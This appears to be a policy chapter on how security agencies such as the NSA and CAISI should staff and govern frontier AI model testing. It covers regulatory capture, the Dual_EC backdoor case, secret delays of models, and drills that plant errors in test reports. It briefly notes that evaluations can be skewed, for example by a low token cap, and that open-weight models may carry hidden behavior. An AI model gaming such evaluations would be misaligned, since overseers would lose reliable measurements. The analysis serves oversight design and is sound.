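The best arrangement is probably a mix of levy and taxpayer funding. A levy could pay for the computing used to test American companies' models before release, because that cost grows with the number and ability of the models. Taxpayers should pay for the researchers' salaries and the secret tests, which serve the agency's own needs. They will also have to pay for testing most Chinese models, because a Chinese developer that publishes its weights has no reason to pay the levy.

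## The risk of capture

A testing team that needs no company money can still end up serving a company. Economists and political scientists use the term capture for when a body that should protect the public comes to serve an interest it oversees or depends on. Most of the theory is about regulators, such as railroad and airline commissions. Security agencies mostly buy and test AI models, but the NSA's power to designate covered frontier models brings it close to a regulator's role, and companies also have reasons to win over a buyer.

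### Theories of capture

The economist George Stigler published the best-known theory of capture in 1971, although his article never used the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*. He argued that industries generally obtain the regulation they want, and that it is "designed and operated primarily for [their] benefit". A few companies each gain a lot from a favorable rule, so they will pay to get it, while millions of consumers each lose a little and rarely organize. ProMarket (2021) includes jobs after politics among the rewards an industry can offer officials.

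The theory of regulatory capture fits frontier AI fairly well, since three companies make the leading American models and almost anyone could suffer from a cyberattack. But the theory predicts that industry always wins, so it can't explain why officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw two products.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, argue that people diagnose capture far too easily. One of their examples is an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the railroads' regulator. Olney expected the regulator to side with the railroads more and more as it aged. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture, but it shows only what one interested observer predicted.

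Carpenter and Moss ask for three kinds of evidence of capture. First, a critic should say what the public interest requires, in terms that others could show to be wrong. Second, the critic should show that policy moved away from the public interest and toward the industry's. Third, because a company that benefits from a decision may have just been lucky, the critic should show that the industry intended the change and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

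By this standard, nobody outside government can say whether the companies captured the testing framework of August 2026. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft, and the final version apparently leaves important terms undefined, so capture is possible. But to show that it happened, a critic would have to compare drafts that the White House has kept private.

Capture also comes in degrees. Weak capture reduces the public benefit of a policy but still leaves the public better off than without it, while strong capture makes the policy worse than nothing. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is far less common. If company pressure weakens a test so that it misses more flawed models, the capture is weak as long as the test is still better than none. The capture would become strong if agencies trusted the weakened test so much that they dropped their other precautions.

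Other scholars have studied influence that involves no reward. James Kwak's chapter on the financial crisis in Carpenter and Moss's book describes "cultural capture", in which officials come to share an industry's view because they identify with its people, know them socially or admire them. Relying on an industry for information can have a similar effect. Officials who know little about a technology ask the people who know most, and *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that the dominant technology companies that supply this expertise "are not disinterested".

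### Evidence from AI policy

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, is the most detailed study of how AI companies influence American policy. In January and February 2024, the researchers held 17 interviews with AI policy experts. Two were with congressional staffers, one current and one former. The rest were with people at research organizations, think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, and four of these were in Europe. The researchers did not contact anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed the experts a list of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

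The table gives the most common answers. The last column adds hypothetical examples for a security agency.

| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | What it might look like at a security agency |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies persuade officials to test for hacking and neglect other dangers |
| Advocacy | 13 | Executives argue for a higher threshold in private meetings |
| Academic capture | 10 | A company funds the professor whom the agency asks for a second opinion |
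| Information management | 9 | A company shares its reassuring test results and withholds the others |
| Status | 7 | Officials trust a famous engineer over their own testers |
| Media capture | 7 | Agency leaders act on company claims that reporters have repeated |

Most of the experts interviewed did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. They worried more about weak rules, or none, than about strict rules that would keep out competitors. Only three interviewees discussed strict rules of that kind.

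The counts show what experts considered important, not how often each method works. Showing interviewees a list may also have prompted some answers. No interviewee was a serving intelligence official, and the interviews took place more than two years before the NSA got its role in designating models. The study therefore provides a good list of what to watch for, but weak evidence about the NSA.

Later research has not settled how much capture there is. Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), sorted 27 methods of capture into five categories and found 249 instances in 100 news articles. They say they did not try to measure the extent of capture. Their count also depends on what reporters chose to cover, and few of the instances would meet Carpenter and Moss's standard.

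Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, studied 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. Businesses should have supplied more if they were overwhelming officials with technical material. The researchers found little support for the idea that companies capture policy through public comments alone.

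This is only partly reassuring for a security agency, because the classified testing criteria never went out for public comment. Universities and civil society groups supply much of their evidence through public comment, so the agencies lost that channel, while the largest companies still saw a draft of the framework.

### Four channels into a security agency

Stock is the most direct channel. If an adviser owns $2 million of a company's shares and a favorable finding would raise the price by 5%, the finding is worth $100,000 to the adviser. An unfavorable finding about a rival could be worth as much. The best-known case in AI is that of Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who became a shareholder in and adviser to the AI company Mistral. Two of Wei and colleagues' interviewees independently brought up his lobbying for a provision in the European Union's AI Act that would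 have exempted Mistral from some requirements. He had already left government, so the case is better evidence of what a well-connected shareholder might do than of what an adviser inside an agency might do. The Army's commissioned executives are a closer parallel, though nobody has shown that they misused their positions.

Staff can also be influenced by jobs they hope to get. Paul Nakasone joined OpenAI's board in June 2024, about four months after he stepped down as NSA director. His move shows current officials what may be available to them, though it isn't evidence that he favored OpenAI in office. The people Wei and colleagues interviewed disagreed about how much such moves matter in AI. One expected them to become as common as they are in the defense industry once regulation could decide whether a company survived.

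A tester who wants a job at Anthropic might go easy on Claude, or might look especially hard for flaws in it, because companies hire people who are good at finding them. The danger is probably greater in judgments that nobody will check, such as whether an odd result deserves another week of work.

Companies can influence a result by helping to design the test. DeepSeek's choice of benchmarks made its model look about six months closer to the American leaders than CAISI's choice did. In a safety test, a company might prefer its model to look weaker, and it could achieve that with a low token cap, without falsifying any numbers. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies like to argue about technical details, and compared this to debating the military using the military's own statistics.

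The last channel of capture is access to models. Because the American testing system is voluntary, a company that dislikes a harsh report can send its next model late or with more restrictions. It doesn't have to threaten this, since testers can see that it might happen. There is no public case of an American company punishing the NSA in this way, and in June 2026 it was the government that cut off Mythos 5. The risk is greatest for a team whose budget or reputation depends on seeing every new model early.

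### Whether in-house experts prevent capture

In-house experts are a good defense against some of these methods. They can notice a low token cap, ask for results a company left out, and propose a different test, while an agency without them may not know there is anything to ask about.

In-house teams are a weaker defense against capture that comes from a shared background or the hope of a job, and they can make both problems worse. The people who best understand frontier models usually learned about them at one of three companies, where they may still have friends and may want to work again. A 30-person team whose members stay for two years on average loses about 15 people a year, so after ten years it would have about 150 former members. If many of them worked for AI companies, current staff would regularly be testing the products of former colleagues who knew how the secret tests worked.

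One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees thought technical staff in congressional offices sometimes make the most extreme regulation less likely. This effect could be a sign of capture, or of experts stopping a bad idea. Nobody can tell the two apart without a separate account of what the public interest requires, so Carpenter and Moss demand one.

An agency can reduce the risk of capture by recruiting from a mix of backgrounds, including mathematicians who have spent their careers at the NSA and have fewer ties to AI companies. It can also bar testers from working on their former employers' models, but it would then lose the use of what they know about those models. If four of its ten senior testers came from OpenAI, three from Anthropic and three from Google, only six could work on an OpenAI model, and none of them would have inside knowledge of it. A sensible compromise would be to let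 the former OpenAI staff explain the model but have others draw the conclusions.

### The NSA and the flawed encryption standard

Experts can also serve the interests of the agency that employs them. The best-documented example involves the NSA and NIST, which now share the testing of AI models.

Encryption keys are generated from random numbers, so anyone who can predict those numbers can work out the keys. In 2006, NIST published a standard that included a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG, which the NSA had helped to develop. The generator uses two published points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve, which is a set of points with a rule for adding them. It also keeps a secret number, *s*. At each step, it computes *sQ* and outputs most of the digits of that point's horizontal coordinate. It then computes *sP* and uses that point's horizontal coordinate as the next *s*.

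The generator is safe only if nobody knows how *P* and *Q* are related. Suppose that whoever chose them picked a number *d* and set *P* = *dQ*. That person can take one output, try the 65,536 possibilities for the 16 missing bits and recover *sQ*. Multiplying by *d* gives the point that the generator uses for its next secret number:

*d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*

From then on, they can predict every number the generator produces. To everyone else, the output looks almost random.

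Researchers raised concerns at the time. In 2013, news reports based on documents leaked by former NSA contractor Edward Snowden claimed that the agency had used its influence over NIST to insert a backdoor into a cryptographic standard. Experts who reviewed NIST's process in 2014 concluded that it had ignored the concerns because it lacked expertise in some areas of cryptography and trusted the NSA too much, according to Computerworld's *Overreliance on the NSA led to weak crypto standard, NIST advisers find*. One of them, the Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten, thought NIST had believed in good faith that there was no backdoor, according to FCW's *Panel recommends NIST declare independence from NSA* (2014).

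The case comes closer to Carpenter and Moss's standard than anything yet known about AI companies. The public needed a secure generator, NIST approved one with a serious weakness, and leaked documents suggested intent. The NSA isn't an industry, but Carpenter and Moss accept that other interests can capture a policy. But the public evidence doesn't prove that anyone at the NSA had the number *d*.

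In the Dual_EC case, NIST was vulnerable because it had too few experts of its own, which is a strong argument for in-house expertise in AI testing. But the NSA had plenty of experts, which made its advice hard to challenge. Felten advised that NIST should use the NSA's expertise but "must not defer to NSA on security-relevant decisions". In 2026, the national cyber director proposed an AI testing center within the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. A Lawfare article strongly supported the idea because of the intelligence agencies' expertise. The history of Dual_EC suggests that expertise isn't a sufficient reason to put the center there.

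### Exploiting and repairing flaws

The NSA both protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones, which gives it a reason to keep software flaws secret. Access Now, a digital rights group, called this dual mission a threat to all users.

In 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools taken from the NSA. Fortune reported in April that Microsoft had quietly patched the flaws the tools exploited. In May, the WannaCry ransomware used one of those flaws to spread through computers that still lacked the patch, disrupting hospitals and businesses.

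The government decides whether to disclose flaws through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Its 2017 charter generally favored disclosure but also made the NSA the secretariat. AI models could find far more flaws for such a process to review. If an agency's models found 6,202 serious vulnerabilities, the number Anthropic reported in June, and the agency kept only 1% of them secret, 62 would stay unpatched.

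The same conflict affects the NSA's reported plan to require a first look at significant code-breaking findings. The plan has a good defensive purpose, since the agency could warn the operators of secret networks before anyone else learns of a weakness. But the country's main code-breakers would also learn of the weakness before most of the people who could fix it. Geller (2026) reports in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that large companies and independent experts think such controls would hurt national security. A Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, says a clearance requirement would be the tightest American restriction on cryptography since the 1990s, when the government tried and failed to control many advanced encryption programs.

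Designating AI models creates a milder conflict of interest. The agency that decides whether a model is covered may also get early use of it as a powerful hacking tool, which would give it a reason to set the threshold low.

### Models held back in secret

In December 2026, VandeHei reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down. He compared the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". He wrote that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models, but he did not say that the NSA had made those decisions. He did not identify the models or explain why officials had kept the arrangement quiet.

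Two days later, the NSA said it was not slowing technology. Barrett describes that statement as a response to reports about code-breaking research, so it doesn't clearly cover the other models. VandeHei's account is also hard to reconcile with the voluntary system in the June executive order, though a company might still agree to an informal request from an agency that is both its customer and an authority on the dangers of its product.

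VandeHei called what he had learned "smart, proactive thinking", and he may be right about the individual decisions. A model that can break into power companies shouldn't come out on schedule just because the government has no public procedure for delaying it.

Secrecy makes capture of either kind very hard to detect. If officials delay one company's model by three weeks, its rivals gain three weeks of sales. The reason might be a real danger, a rival's lobbying or the NSA's wish to use the model first, and outsiders couldn't tell which. When the government restricted models openly in June, people could at least argue about it. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that limiting access to advanced models could undercut the president's own strategy, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

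### Safeguards

Requiring advisers to sell their company stock removes the most obvious conflict of interest, since they no longer gain directly when the price goes up. Compliance is easy to check, and federal tax law reduces the cost of selling. But the rule doesn't address conflicts from future jobs or old friendships, and employees of private companies can't always sell their shares. The evidence for the rule is mostly common sense about incentives. Wei and colleagues recommend stronger ethics requirements, but their interviews can't show whether such requirements change decisions.

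Waiting periods are meant to make a future company job less tempting. Federal law already limits how former officials can represent companies before the government, but it doesn't generally stop testers from joining a company whose model they tested. A one-year ban on such moves would be stricter, though its effect might be modest. A senior researcher who could earn nearly $4 million more at a company over five years would still gain about $3.2 million over the four years after the ban. The ban would also deter recruits unless the agency paid departing staff while they waited. Paying 15 people a year at the ordinary federal pay ceiling would cost about $3 million, or 11% of the 30-person team's $27.1 million budget. Limiting the ban to people who make final judgments would cost less and be easier to defend.

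A second team that repeats some of the tests is a better safeguard, because it works whatever the motive for a biased result. Suppose 10 of a team's 100 results are biased. If the second team repeats 20 tests chosen at random, it has about a 90% chance of including at least one of the 10. It then has to distinguish bias from luck, which may mean repeating the same test many times. The second team also needs a different employer, because two NSA teams would share the agency's interest in keeping a flaw secret.

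Outside researchers found the problem in the Dual_EC random number generator, and in 2007 two Microsoft employees publicly explained how a backdoor could work. The generator still stayed in the standard until after the Snowden leak. A second team can therefore catch what the first one missed or concealed, but someone must be required to respond to its findings.

Reports to Congress could create that obligation. The intelligence committees can receive secrets that the public can't, including a list of delayed models and the reasons for each delay. But members need staff who can question a technical report, and the experts in Wei and colleagues' study described the revolving door as pervasive in Congress. Companies also help fund some technical staff there. Congress also seems more likely to act on a secret problem after it becomes public. In the case of encryption, Representative Alan Grayson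 proposed barring the use of defense funds for consultation between the NSA and NIST in June 2014, a year after the leaks began.

Publication has the strongest supporting evidence. After the Dual_EC affair, NIST began requiring standards to acknowledge the NSA's contributions. NIST (2015) also promised to disclose comments on drafts, including the NSA's, unless the law clearly prevented it. It put another $6 million into cryptographic security work and committed to open competitions where experts had not agreed on an approach. In 2022, during one such competition for post-quantum encryption, two Belgian researchers used an ordinary computer to break SIKE, a candidate that NIST had not yet standardized. NIST changed several things at once, so it is unclear how much each reform helped, but outsiders did catch a failure that official reviewers had missed.

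AI testers can't publish everything immediately, because attackers could exploit flaws that haven't been fixed. They could publish after a fixed delay instead. Ninety days after a model's release or cancellation, for example, the government could disclose how long officials had held it back, which agency had asked for this, what general danger they had cited and whether a second team had agreed. An official who wanted a longer delay would have to sign a written reason and send it to Congress. Without a fixed date and a named official, the agency that made the decision could keep postponing outside review of it.

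## Dividing the work between staff and outsiders

Even after ruling out advisers with a stake in the answer, an agency has to decide which work to give to outsiders and which to its own employees. Economists have studied how companies make a similar choice when they need a part or a service. Unlike companies, American agencies must also follow rules that reserve some work for government employees.

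### The economics of making or buying

A carmaker can make its own headlights or buy them. If it buys them, it has to pay the supplier's price, but also find the supplier, write a contract, check what arrives and renegotiate when something changes. Economists call these extra burdens transaction costs, and Oliver Williamson shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics for his work on them. In his prize lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, Williamson (2009) credited this work partly to a job in the Justice Department's antitrust division, where he saw the need to combine economics with the study of organizations.

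In Williamson's theory, the choice between staff and outsiders depends mainly on how specialized the work is, how uncertain it is and how often the buyer needs it. Suppose a testing firm spends a year building a mock copy of an agency's classified network. No other customer can use the copy, and no rival firm has one. When the contract comes up for renewal, the firm can raise its price by almost as much as it would cost the agency to start again elsewhere. The agency can threaten to leave the firm with a copy it can't sell. Employing the people who build the copy avoids most of this bargaining. Contracting out a standard hacking benchmark causes much less trouble, because several firms can run it.

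Employees also have an advantage over contractors when the work is hard to predict. No contract can list everything a tester should do when a model behaves unexpectedly, but a manager can give an employee a new assignment.

Whether to use staff or an outside firm depends partly on how often the agency needs evaluations. Four testers cost about $1.4 million a year at the Institute for Progress's estimate of $350,000 each. Suppose an outside firm charges $200,000 per evaluation, and the agency spends another $50,000 on contracting and checking. Leaving out computing, which either group would need, the in-house team becomes cheaper at six evaluations a year. An agency that needs only two should buy them, unless it has reasons other than cost to use its own staff.

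Williamson (1999) applied the theory to government, arguing that public bureaucracy suits only some transactions. The article concentrates on what the political scientist James Q. Wilson called "sovereign transactions", such as foreign affairs. A president needs diplomats to be loyal and to report honestly, and paying them for results could undermine both. A diplomat with a steady salary and a secure job has less to gain from slanting a report. The same is true of someone who tests whether a model can break into military networks.

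*A Critical Assessment of Transaction Cost Theory and Governance of Public Services* (Dagdeviren and Robertson, 2015) disputes Williamson's proposition that public governance is a last resort when all else fails, and calls his framework underdeveloped and too focused on sovereign administration. The paper covers water and sanitation, so its criticism applies less to security agencies, whose work is close to diplomacy. A bigger problem for these agencies is that the make-or-buy choice assumes the buyer could make the thing itself. An agency with a legal ceiling on pay may be unable to hire a particular expert. The theory is therefore a better guide to which posts to fill first than to how many an agency can fill.

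### Work reserved for government employees

The main American policy on this division is the Office of Federal Procurement Policy's *Policy Letter 11-01, Performance of Inherently Governmental and Critical Functions* (2011). It bars contractors from "inherently governmental" functions, which are so closely tied to the public interest that federal employees must perform them. Justia's *Executive Office of the President February 13, 2012* (2012) lists a correction confirming that the policy covers defense as well as civilian agencies.

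A function can be inherently governmental because of the nature of the work, such as arresting someone or representing the country at an international meeting, or because of the discretion it involves. Anyone who can commit the government to one of several courses of action has to be an employee, unless existing rules already narrow the choice and subject it to real oversight. Contractors may give advice, develop options and choose their own technical methods, provided that an official can overrule them.

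An official's signature isn't always enough to satisfy the policy. A contractor's work can come so close to the final product that the contractor effectively makes the decision, and agencies have to consider whether officials will have enough time to review the work properly. For example, a contractor might run the secret benchmark and report that a model falls below the threshold for a covered frontier model. If the NSA's director has only a few days left and nobody who can question the report, the contractor has in practice decided whether the model is covered.

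More than 30,000 people commented on the draft policy, nearly all of them by form letter. The largest group wanted, among other things, to reserve all intelligence activities for government employees. The final list reserves only the "direction and control" of intelligence operations, so contractors can still do a lot of classified AI testing.

The policy has two categories between reserved work and ordinary services. Agencies may give contractors work "closely associated" with reserved functions, such as preparing a technical evaluation of bids, but they must give special consideration to using employees and watch any contractors more closely. "Critical" functions are those an agency needs in order to keep control of its mission. Contractors may perform these too, as long as the agency keeps enough skilled employees, including enough to continue the work if a contractor defaults. The Office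 of Federal Procurement Policy has not set a number for "enough". Federally funded research centers can do work in both categories.

The government's purchasing rules, the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), apply the same principle to individual contracts. The version in *FAR Overhaul* reserves decisions about what to buy and whether to accept a contractor's product for government employees. Evaluating another contractor's performance generally isn't reserved, though it can be in some cases. A firm such as Irregular could therefore test Anthropic's model for the Pentagon, but an official would have to accept or reject it. Before paying outsiders to evaluate bids, an agency must also determine that neither it nor any other federal agency has enough qualified people, so it has to consider CAISI's staff. The section doesn't cover people who join through personnel appointments, including the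 temporary experts whom agencies appoint.

These provisions are not settled. The Department of Defense's *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 7* is a temporary deviation, in force until the department rescinds it or incorporates it into the regular rules. The law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026) describes a June proposal to move the text on inherently governmental functions to the part of the FAR about services. According to Pillsbury, another law firm, the proposals would also remove the requirements for "A-76" competitions, the government's make-or-buy procedure, in which its staff and private firms competed for the same work.

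### A broader list

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, claims more for the federal government. Writing for it in March 2026, Salvador, Crovitz and Mahmood, in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, list these functions as ones the private sector cannot fill:

- "horizon-scanning", or working out where AI is heading, so that the government can remove obstacles such as energy shortages early
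- comprehensively assessing AI systems for abilities that matter to national security, evaluating foreign AI and coordinating classified threat assessments across agencies
- buying AI systems for the government and getting agencies to use them

The list is convincing about classified assessments and purchasing, where officials have information or authority that nobody else has. It goes too far on foreign AI, since anyone with enough chips can test a Chinese model whose weights are public, and private groups also track trends in AI. Salvador and colleagues argue that a small team of informed analysts could have predicted the rise in energy demand, but those analysts would not have needed to work for the government. Their argument would be stronger if it said that the government needs someone who will read such a forecast and has the standing to act on it.

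The list is also about the federal government as a whole. It leaves open whether the testers should work at the NSA, CAISI or a national laboratory.

### Six questions for each piece of work

An agency should first split each task into smaller activities, as the policy letter recommends, and reserve for its own staff any decision that commits the government. It can then ask six questions about the remaining activities.

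Work that involves secrets needs people with clearances, though they can be employees of a research center. A clearance may not be enough, depending on whom the secret is being kept from. An unreleased model, for example, has to stay hidden from the developer's rivals, so a rival's engineers can't help test it even if they have clearances.

An agency can sometimes check an outsider's answer with far less effort than doing the work itself. July's attack on HAWK, for example, was hard to find but is easy to confirm. There is no similarly easy way to check a forecast of what next year's model will do. When checking takes nearly as much effort as doing the work, the agency should do the work itself or hire two outsiders with different interests.

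When deciding whether to use an outsider, the agency should compare its deadline for an answer with the time it takes to get the outsider in place. A firm that can finish the work in two days is no use in an emergency if signing the contract takes two months.

*Does the outsider gain from one answer?* A company can supply facts about its own model, but someone else should draw the conclusions.

*How steady is the demand?* Regular work justifies a salary, while a standby contract is usually better value for rare work.

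*How fast does the knowledge go out of date?* Skill at designing tests lasts, but knowing which prompts work best with a particular model may be useful for only a few months. To keep that knowledge current, the agency needs people who constantly work with new models, whether they are staff or outsiders.

A problem with secrets, deadlines or conflicts of interest can disqualify an outsider who does well on everything else, so just counting the answers that favor employees would be a mistake. The other three questions mostly affect how many employees the agency needs.

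| Task | Secrets | Can staff check the answer? | Deadline | Who gains | Demand | Knowledge lasts | Suggested division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging a new model | For some targets | Partly, by repeating runs | Up to 30 days | The developer and its rivals | Steady, with rushes | Months | Staff build secret tasks and officials decide; an institute or contractor does most of the elicitation |
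| Tracking foreign AI | For intelligence on developers | Yes, if the weights are public | Weeks | American developers | Steady | Months | A civilian institute tests; staff add the intelligence |
| Buying systems | For the agency's own data | Yes, on a sample | Months | The seller | Uneven | Months for rankings, years for test design | A contractor with no stake compares models; officials choose |
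| Protecting models | For threats and the company's defenses | Partly, since a failed break-in doesn't prove security | Months, or hours after a theft | The company | Steady | Years | Existing security staff lead, with company engineers and research centers |
| Responding to incidents | Often | Rarely in time | Hours | The company involved | Rare | Years for the basics | A few staff lead; cleared outsiders stand by |
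| Advising leaders | Often | Rarely, for forecasts | Hours or days | Many outside experts | Steady | Months | Staff write the advice; outsiders supply evidence and objections |

Some of these entries are debatable. For instance, American developers might want a Chinese rival to look strong when they ask for government support and weak when they talk to customers.

Tracking foreign AI is the easiest of the six tasks to outsource, because several organizations can run the same weights and compare results. Advising leaders may take the fewest people, but it is hard to outsource. A minister who asks at short notice whether to restrict a model needs an answer from someone who has seen the secret evidence and doesn't work for the model's owner.

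### Three illustrations

The following cases are invented, and their workloads are guesses chosen to show the reasoning. Each evaluation takes four testers three weeks, and each tester has 40 working weeks a year after leave and training.

| Staff mainly working on | Signals intelligence agency | Analysis office | Allied country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running evaluations | 12 | Shared | 4 |
| Building secret tasks and mock networks | 4 | None | 3 |
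| Fine-tuning and examining models | 4 | None | 3 |
| Incidents | 4 | None | Shared |
| Purchasing | 3 | Shared | Shared |
| Advice and foreign AI | 3 | Shared | 2 |
| Total | 30 | 3 | 12 |

**A large signals intelligence agency.** This agency has to judge 20 models a year against secret targets, which takes 240 weeks of work, enough for six full-time testers. But companies don't space their releases evenly, and if three models arrive at once, the agency needs 12 testers. In quieter weeks, they can reproduce other organizations' results and replace tests that have become too easy. With four people on incidents, each is on call one week in four. The other posts cover work that outsiders can't easily do, either because it involves secret networks or because the agency needs a quick answer from someone with no product to sell.

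A team of 30 would cost about $27 million a year with federal pay and computing at OpenAI's October level. Salvador and colleagues propose letting each agency hire up to 20 AI experts outside the normal pay rules, enough for two-thirds of the team. The agency should leave most unclassified testing to the civilian institute and consult the national laboratories on biology and chemistry. A research center could repeat a random sample of the agency's results. The agency would also want cleared engineers from at least two competing AI companies to help run their models.

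The total depends on when the models are released. If releases were spread evenly through the year, six testers would be enough and the team would shrink to 24.

A small analysis office in a defense ministry has 25 analysts who write about foreign armed forces, and AI comes up more and more often in their work. Each year the office reads ten outside evaluations closely enough to rerun parts of them, which takes two weeks per evaluation. It also answers 30 questions from ministers, which take half a week each, and spends ten weeks on a purchase. This adds up to 45 weeks of work. An AI specialist works 40 weeks a year. If a quarter of that time goes to practicing on new models, each specialist has 30 weeks left, so the office needs one and a half specialists.

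It should still create three posts. If people stay two years and each vacancy lasts nine months, each post is empty 27% of the time. With two posts, both would be empty for nearly four weeks a year, and on average fewer than one and a half people would be at work. With three, all would be empty for only about a week a year.

These three need only basic technical skills. They should be able to run a model with tools and recognize a bad test. The office has no reason to train models, and its staff can rent chips by the hour. It should get its evaluations from the civilian institute and keep a standing contract with a research center for questions that need more people.

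For an allied country with no frontier AI company, the main worry is losing access to frontier models. The companies that build them answer to another government, which may restrict a model without warning, as Washington did in June 2026. The ally might also see models only after release.

A country in this position probably can't afford a team in every ministry, so it should have one national team shared by all of them. Four testers could evaluate about 13 models a year, which is enough to cover the most important ones. Three people would build mock versions of the country's own power grid and government networks, because no foreign institute is likely to do that for it. Another three would adapt and examine open-weight models as a fallback for the country. The best of these are Chinese, and the team would have to check them for hidden behavior and keep them on isolated machines. Two more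 people would advise ministers and work with foreign institutes.

Britain's AI Security Institute and the American center would be the obvious partners. The ally has something to trade, such as tests in its own language or results from equipment that its partners don't use. It should buy models from at least two companies, preferably based in different countries, though at the end of 2026 that is hard without accepting a weaker second model.

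### Signs of a bad arrangement

An agency can fill every post and still depend on its suppliers. One sign is that officials repeat company figures they can't explain. If officials write in a briefing paper that a model succeeds at 73% of expert hacking tasks, somebody on the staff should be able to state the token cap, the number of attempts and the version tested without asking the company.

Another sign is that the agency can't settle a disagreement between two outside experts. Suppose one firm reports that a model can take over a company network and another reports that it can't. A competent employee would ask both firms for their records. If these showed that one firm had allowed the model 10 million tokens and the other 100 million, the employee would order a few runs to test whether that explains the different results. An agency without such a person tends to assume the truth lies somewhere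 in between or to believe the more famous firm.

Slowness is the easiest sign to measure. If an agency takes four months to produce its first independent result on a new model, the best models may by then handle tasks twice as long, given the recent pace of progress. A rough result within a week and a fuller one within a month seem like reasonable targets.

The delay may be due to a company refusing access rather than to the staff, so it is fairest to time the team on an open-weight model, which it can download on the day of release. If a good team takes five days with the open-weight model and five months with a closed American one, the agency needs a better access agreement more than new staff.

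The in-house team is probably too large if it mostly repeats tests that the civilian institute has already published and no decision changes as a result. In that case, some of its members would be more useful at the institute.

### Planting errors to test the staff

An agency can also test its staff directly by planting mistakes in a supplier's test reports. Airports do something similar when they add fake images of weapons to X-ray scans of real bags.

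Suppose an inspector who doesn't manage the testing team prepares 20 reports and plants one serious error in each of ten. One report might leave failed attempts out of the success rate. Another might be based on a test that used an old version of the model, or a mock network with its defenses switched off. The errors should vary, because a person who is good at spotting bad arithmetic may know nothing about elicitation. The ten clean reports would catch a team that objects to everything.

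If the team has to find at least eight of the ten errors to pass, a team that normally catches 90% of such errors has a 93% chance of passing, and one that catches half has about a 5% chance. These odds assume that the errors are about equally hard to find, which they won't be, so the inspector should look at which errors the team missed as well as how many. The agency could also allow no more than two false alarms among the clean reports.

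The supplier shouldn't plant the errors or learn the results, since it would find out which mistakes it could get away with. A research center could run the drill instead. The inspector also has to keep the true reports and correct the false ones before anyone relies on them, because otherwise the drill could lead an official to approve a dangerous model.

Staff who know about the drills may read more carefully for a while, which is helpful. They should be free to use their usual tools, including AI agents, because the drills are meant to test the agency's whole process.

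A team that fails may need training, different people or more time per report. Under the policy letter, an agency should draw up a plan to hire or train staff if it relies so much on contractors for critical work that it risks losing control of its mission. Carrying out the plan could easily take a year. Until then, the agency could ask CAISI or a research center to repeat a supplier's most important runs before an official acts on the results.
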